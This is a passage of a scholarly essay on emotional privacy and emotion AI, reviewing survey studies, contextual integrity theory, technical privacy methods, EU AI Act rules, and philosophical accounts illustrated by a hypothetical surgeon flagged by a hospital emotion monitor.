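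Differences among minoritized people were larger than differences between the samples, so an average over all minoritized participants hides much of the variation. In the minoritized sample, transgender and non-binary participants were 15.3 points less comfortable than men with emotion inference in healthcare. Black participants were more comfortable with it than white participants, by 6.7 points in the minoritized sample and 10.7 points in the representative sample. At work, Asian participants in the minoritized sample were 8.1 points less comfortable than white participants.

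Roemmich and Andalibi suggest that Black participants may underestimate the risks or see greater benefits. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, but some Black participants wrote that emotion AI might help combat racial discrimination, which is a reason to be comfortable with it even if they recognize the risks. Others feared it would make discrimination worse.

Participants also rated how sensitive they considered different kinds of information. In the representative sample, emotional information held by an employer had a higher median rating than health or genetic information. In the minoritized sample, its median rating was the lowest of all the types listed, though the same people rated it the most sensitive when held by a healthcare provider. This complicates the proposal to treat emotional data as sensitive everywhere, because people's ratings depend on who holds it.

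### Purpose as a sixth parameter

Nissenbaum's five parameters do not include purpose. Roemmich and Andalibi set out to hold all five fixed within each setting while varying the purpose, and found that comfort changed. They therefore propose purpose as a sixth parameter. In their main example, diagnosis in healthcare, the representative sample rated early diagnosis of neurological disorders 2.2 points above the reference and early diagnosis of mental illness 2.0 points below it. Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that only the purpose can explain the difference, because both diagnoses serve the aims of healthcare and the patient, provider and consent are the same in each case.

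The example does not fully isolate purpose, because diagnoses of dementia and depression are also different types of information, and information type is already one of the five parameters. Some of the other purposes change a parameter too. For instance, sharing inferences with academic researchers adds a recipient.

A better comparison in the same data is between two purposes that both concern an individual's mental health. One is to infer it, with no use stated. The other is to identify people who need support, so that the organization can plan its mental health resources. Participants rated the second purpose between 4 and 8 points higher in both settings and both samples. The two purposes involve nearly the same information and differ mainly in how it will be used. In independent research, *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, Gilbert, Vitak and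 Shilton surveyed American Facebook users with a similar design and also found that the purpose of data use affected their comfort.

Purpose affects people's judgments, but this does not yet show that the theory needs a new parameter. A defender of Nissenbaum could treat purpose as a transmission principle, such as "the provider may use this only to diagnose dementia." Roemmich acknowledges that people who apply the theory often do this. Purpose also enters the theory when Nissenbaum judges a new information flow by whether it serves the aims of its setting.

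Roemmich and Andalibi answer that the aims of the setting don't predict the results. Employers ordinarily aim to assess performance, yet this purpose lowered workers' comfort, clearly so in the minoritized sample. Academic research raised comfort in the representative sample, even though it has little to do with most workplaces. But Nissenbaum's test is whether an information flow is legitimate, and people can be uncomfortable with a legitimate appraisal.

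In the dissertation, Roemmich interprets the same result about performance as support for the theory, because the higher aims of a workplace include dignity and fair treatment. Either reading is possible, which is a problem for contextual integrity because whoever describes the aims of a workplace can largely decide which information flows count as appropriate. Naming the purpose separately does not solve this problem, but it makes the employer commit to a use that others can check.

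The practical part of the proposal is therefore stronger than the theoretical part. A survey question or policy about emotion inference is incomplete if it omits the purpose, whether purpose counts as a sixth parameter or as a kind of transmission principle. Nissenbaum seems open to the change. Roemmich and Andalibi report that she acknowledged the importance of purpose was less clear when she developed the theory. They recommend that organizations test whether a use delivers its promised benefit before adopting it, and that people be able to consent to each purpose separately and withdraw later. Separate consent would be more useful to a patient who can refuse and still get treatment than to the call-center workers who had to sign or lose their jobs.

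### Norms set by majorities

The second criticism is that established norms may be the norms of people with power. Roemmich and Andalibi take this argument from the privacy researchers Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte. If most employers monitor their staff, monitoring becomes normal, and a new kind of monitoring looks like a small step. Diamantis raises a related worry in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. He argues that contextual integrity, as a legal standard, would systematically favor corporations that want more data and shrink individuals' privacy.

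As Roemmich describes Nissenbaum's theory, a full evaluation of a practice considers not only established norms but also whose interests are involved and whether the benefits and risks are just by local standards. A common practice that placed an unfair burden on transgender patients could fail that evaluation. The criticism applies more strongly to researchers who infer a society's norms from a national average. The representative sample included only six transgender or non-binary people. In healthcare, its estimate for them was 6.3 points below that for men, with a standard error of 11, which was too imprecise to distinguish a large difference from none. The difference became clear only in the minoritized sample, which included 44 transgender or non-binary people.

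Part of the criticism also applies to the theory itself, because local standards of justice can contain the same prejudices as local norms. To address this, Roemmich proposes a minimum standard of human dignity, based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities a person needs for a dignified life. A flow of information would fail this standard if it foreseeably undermined one of these capabilities, even where local norms allowed it.

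The survey cannot show where that minimum lies, because comfort ratings show that groups disagree but not whose judgment should prevail. For many healthcare uses, a provider may be able to avoid choosing between groups by leaving emotion inference off unless a patient asks for it. That would respect the transgender patient who does not want it and still help the patient who hopes it will make her doctor listen. This would help less at work, because an employer can pressure people to ask for it.

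## Whether emotional privacy adds anything to the protection of inferred data

In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that tried to build privacy into emotion AI software. Of these papers, 39 described the software's input data, such as videos of faces, as sensitive. Only six discussed the nature of its output data, the emotion inferences, and four of those recognized them as personal or private. Eight papers treated speech as sensitive, while two used it as a less sensitive substitute for facial images.

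### Protecting the video but not the label

Nineteen of the papers used federated learning to keep input data from leaking. For example, a call center that wants to train emotion AI on its workers' webcam videos can send a copy of the model to each worker's laptop. The laptop trains the copy on that worker's videos and sends back only the changes to the model's numerical settings, which a central server combines into a better model. The videos never leave the laptops, so a hacker who breaks into the server can't find them there. But the finished model can still run on a worker's laptop, label her "angry" during a call, and send the label to her manager, because federated learning is meant to protect the videos, not what the model infers from them.

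Encryption and adversarial learning don't usually stop the software from inferring emotions either, because its developers want it to. Encryption scrambles the video so that only someone with the key can read it, and adversarial learning can train a model to ignore a person's age, sex or race.

Chowdhary and colleagues attribute the result to how engineers think about privacy. About a third of the papers treated privacy as data security, and 13 treated it as an obstacle to collecting enough data. This explanation is plausible, but the choice of papers also explains much of the result. People who set out to build emotion AI are unlikely to describe its output as the problem, and not discussing the output is different from denying that it is sensitive.

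Two of the papers describe ways to prevent the inference itself. Testa and colleagues added noise to voice recordings so that software could not recognize the speaker's emotions. Low and colleagues altered facial images to hide micro-expressions, the brief involuntary movements that can appear when people suppress a feeling. Chowdhary and colleagues present both as models. The first could help someone with a smart speaker at home, who might be able to add the noise before the company gets the recording. A call-center worker can't alter her data first, because her employer controls the camera. Engineers could also design the software to keep the emotion label on her laptop, but her employer has little reason to ask for that unless a law requires it.

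### A general right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed such a law in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data companies collect from them, but much less over what companies infer. Under their proposal, a company would have to justify any high-risk inference in advance. An inference is high-risk if it damages privacy or reputation, or if it is hard to verify and is used in an important decision. The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its intended use, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterward.

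This rule would restrict a lot of emotion AI, even though it doesn't mention emotions. The call center would have to justify both inferring workers' moods from a webcam and evaluating workers by those moods. Many current systems would probably fail on reliability alone. That objection gets weaker as the software improves, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the inference was "acceptable" or "damaged privacy". The rule includes no reason why inferring that a worker is angry is worse than inferring that she needs a new laptop. An account of emotional privacy could supply that reason and so help regulators apply the rule.

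Language models strengthen the case for a general rule, because they can infer emotions without being built as emotion AI. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, made a tool that shows ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations. The tool extracts facts the user stated, then draws conclusions the user did not. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, and the tool infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure from work while ill. A law written only for emotion recognition products could easily fail to cover such an inference.

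Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, though most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences seemed wrong or distorted. Others were correct, but the user wanted them hidden or thought the system did not need them. Even participants who said they cared a lot about privacy were generally comfortable with the model's developer making and using inferences. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them, which fits Roemmich and Andalibi's finding that comfort depends on setting and purpose.

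These results suggest that people do not object to every inference about them. But the participants were regular ChatGPT users, who are probably more at ease with it than most people, and none of the uses they rated involved an employer. The tool sorted inferences into identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals, with no separate category for emotions, so the study is a poor test of whether people judge emotional inferences more harshly than other inferences.

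European law already has a rule specifically for emotions. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans emotion AI at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions. Interactions' *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025) dates the ban to August 1, 2024, but that is when the Act entered into force. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover software that infers frustration from the wording of an email. The guidelines also say that the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban does not cover fatigue detection near dangerous machinery. Chowdhary and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States regulates neither emotion data nor emotion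 recognition. Some state privacy laws cover biometrics, but Biometric Update's *Emotion AI excites some businesses, but the legal landscape feels fickle* describes the rules as inconsistent and becoming more so. In the University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard*, Andalibi calls for American regulation of both emotion AI and emotion data.

### Older claims to the privacy of emotions

Roemmich and colleagues said in 2023 that they were introducing the term "emotional privacy", but the idea is much older. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by instant photography and the popular press, argued for a legal right to privacy. They mentioned emotions 12 times, by Chowdhary and colleagues' count. In 1988 the philosopher Anita Allen described privacy as partly a matter of keeping one's mental states out of reach of devices that could reveal or record emotion. E. Akar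 also claimed to introduce the concept of "emotional privacy" in the title of a 2024 book chapter, which Prégent lists.

Chowdhary and colleagues point to two recent accounts of privacy that overlap with emotional privacy. Danielle Citron's idea of intimate privacy concerns access to people's bodies, minds and close relationships, so it easily includes grief and anger. Neil Richards's idea of intellectual privacy protects people from being watched while they read, think and form opinions. It would help the immigration officer who feared that software would identify officers who disliked a policy, because disliking a policy is close to holding a political opinion, but it would help less with a worker's sadness about a sick relative.

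People's interest in keeping their feelings private was therefore known before the 2023 study, which mainly contributed evidence of how workers protect that interest and how doing so burdens them.

### Why a machine is different from a colleague

In 2007 the philosopher Jesper Ryberg asked why a surveillance camera should threaten privacy more than an old lady watching the street from her window. He argued that any morally relevant difference must lie in how the two operate, and he found none. In 2017 he made a similar argument about technology that reads mental states from the brain. Prégent considers the same challenge as it applies to emotion AI. If a colleague may notice that a woman is tense, it is not obvious why a machine should not be allowed to.

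Annabelle Lever replied to Ryberg that the state operates many of these cameras, has the power to coerce people, and owes them a democratic justification. Benjamin Goold pointed out that institutions can monitor people and keep the recordings. These are good reasons to worry about cameras, but Ryberg was not convinced that they show a wrong to privacy. He could say the same about emotion monitoring at work, since a manager's power to fire people makes both emotion inferences and the manager's own observations dangerous.

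Prégent tries to find a difference in how people and machines operate. She distinguishes two levels of emotional privacy, *actual* and *standing*. A woman who blushes loses actual emotional privacy because a feeling has shown against her will. She keeps standing emotional privacy as long as she can manage how easily others read her feelings, for example by laughing off the blush. In Prégent's comparison, a man whispers something sensitive to a friend in a café, and the friend repeats it too loudly. The man has lost control of that remark, but he can still lower his voice or change tables. If someone drugs his drink and he starts blurting out secrets, he has lost the ability to control what he reveals.

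According to Prégent, someone violates a person's right to emotional privacy only by defeating this ability. Human observers normally leave it intact, because they guess from context, make mistakes and accept corrections. Prégent then imagines "fully functional" emotion recognition, which would read everyone correctly all the time. Nobody could then keep a feeling private by looking calm. She compares this change to the way small improvements turned mobile phones into smartphones, a different kind of device.

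This argument answers Ryberg better than the earlier replies do, because it identifies a loss of privacy and not only a danger that follows from it. But Prégent assumes that fully functional technology is by definition different in kind, so the comparison with smartphones illustrates her claim without proving it. She also treats the loss of privacy to an unusually perceptive person as ordinary, yet a woman whose husband could always tell what she felt would be just as unable to hide a feeling from him as from a machine. The relevant difference seems to be whether people can still hide their feelings, and a machine matters because it could make that impossible everywhere at once.

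### Two definitions and one surgeon

In one of Prégent's scenarios, Marie, a senior surgeon in a bitter custody dispute, arrives at work composed. The hospital's emotion monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed", temporarily blocks her from signing pre-operative orders, and prompts a wellbeing debrief. Nurses and doctors look up in surprise and start to see her calm as inauthentic, and her authority suffers.

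On the 2023 definition, privacy over one's emotions, the hospital intrudes on Marie as soon as it infers her distress, even if nobody sees the screen. On Prégent's definition, the wrong is that Marie can no longer be a composed surgeon at work while she struggles with the dispute at home. Both definitions condemn the monitor, but they give different results if the details change:

- **A nurse notices Marie's red eyes.** Prégent counts this as an ordinary loss. The 2023 definition does not explain why it is more acceptable than the monitor.
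- **The monitor is unreliable, and Marie fools it by controlling her face.** She keeps the ability that Prégent wants to protect. Roemmich and colleagues would still count the extra effort as a harm, as they did for the monitored teacher.
- **Only Marie sees the result.** Prégent suggests this as a possible redesign, since it would let Marie keep her composure in front of colleagues. Someone who objects to having her emotions inferred at all would still object.

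The 2023 definition suits the fallible software that employers use now better. Prégent's account may also apply to that software more than one would expect, given that she assumes perfect accuracy. She notes that Marie's colleagues never learned her actual inner state from the alert, but once they had seen it, she could no longer present herself as calm. A false alert would presumably have the same effect if they believed it.

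Prégent seems to have developed her account separately from Andalibi's group. Her bibliography lists no work with Andalibi as first author, and none of the scholars she credits with calling for the protection of emotions worked on the 2023 study. She criticizes the existing literature for concentrating on inner feelings and overlooking what people do socially by expressing them. This criticism fits the wording of the 2023 definition, but not the study itself, which is largely about how workers manage what they show. Prégent also writes that, to her knowledge, no ethical assessment had focused on fully functional emotion recognition. Grill and Andalibi had already asked social media users about accurate inferences, though these were not the focus of their study.

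### What a general rule could miss

Marie's case also shows where a general right to reasonable inferences might give too little protection. The monitor is accurate, and a surgeon's state of mind is relevant to surgery, so the hospital could plausibly justify the inference under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal. In the European Union, it might also try to rely on the safety exception.

Prégent argues that the main theories of privacy also handle the case poorly. If any loss of control over personal information is a violation, every unwanted blush is one. If privacy means limiting access to authorized people, Marie has no grounds for complaint, because the hospital followed its own procedures. Under contextual integrity, the monitor might be acceptable once it had become normal hospital practice. A defender of Nissenbaum could reply that hospitals depend on colleagues trusting a surgeon's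 authority, so the theory can account for what Marie has lost. Prégent proposes keeping Nissenbaum's theory and adding emotional privacy to the moral part of its evaluation.

Emotional privacy therefore adds something to rules about inferred data, because it explains what Marie loses even when the inference is accurate, relevant and authorized. But Prégent treats the right as one that stronger reasons can override, and a serious risk to a patient could be such a reason. The hospital would still have to show that the monitor reduced the risk, and that a less intrusive method, such as asking Marie or a colleague she trusts, would not work as well.

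### Who decides what an emotion means

Marie might also think that the hospital, relying on the monitor, has misinterpreted her distress. She could be upset about the custody dispute and still be perfectly able to operate. Being able to hide her distress would not resolve that complaint. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) objects that existing frameworks cover who protects emotion data and where companies may use emotion AI, but do not directly address who has the final say on what an emotion means.

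Inoshita builds on work by Kim, who in 2026 used the term "affective sovereignty" for the principle that people are the final interpreters of their own emotions. Kim defends the principle on ethical grounds, while Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement. Developers often train emotion AI on labels that human annotators give to faces or texts. Inoshita defines the meaning of an expression as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give it under fixed instructions. Part of the uncertainty about this distribution disappears as more annotators take part, but the rest remains because people really do disagree.

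A small group of annotators cannot reliably measure that remaining disagreement. If three people each choose one of 27 labels, for example, at most three labels can appear, even if a larger group would have used ten. A system trained on such data may still assign high confidence to a single label. Inoshita concludes that this confidence is not evidence that the system has recovered the full meaning, and adds the premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover. Inoshita therefore gives final authority to the person having the emotion, because she has better access to its context.

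The statistics support only part of this conclusion. Annotators are outsiders, so their disagreement shows that outsiders cannot settle what an expression means, but not that the person expressing it can. People sometimes misread their own emotions. For example, a man may not realize he is angry even when he is shouting. The main argument for the person's authority is that she knows the context. This is a good reason to listen to her, but a weaker reason to let her decide every time, especially when someone else's safety is at stake.

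A more modest right to correct the record would let the social media user who feared an "emotion of record" add their own account alongside the software's. It would not require people to be infallible about their feelings. Neither definition of emotional privacy clearly includes such a right. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to challenge inferences comes closer, but it concerns whether the company's inference was reasonable, and a reasonable inference about someone's feelings can still be wrong.
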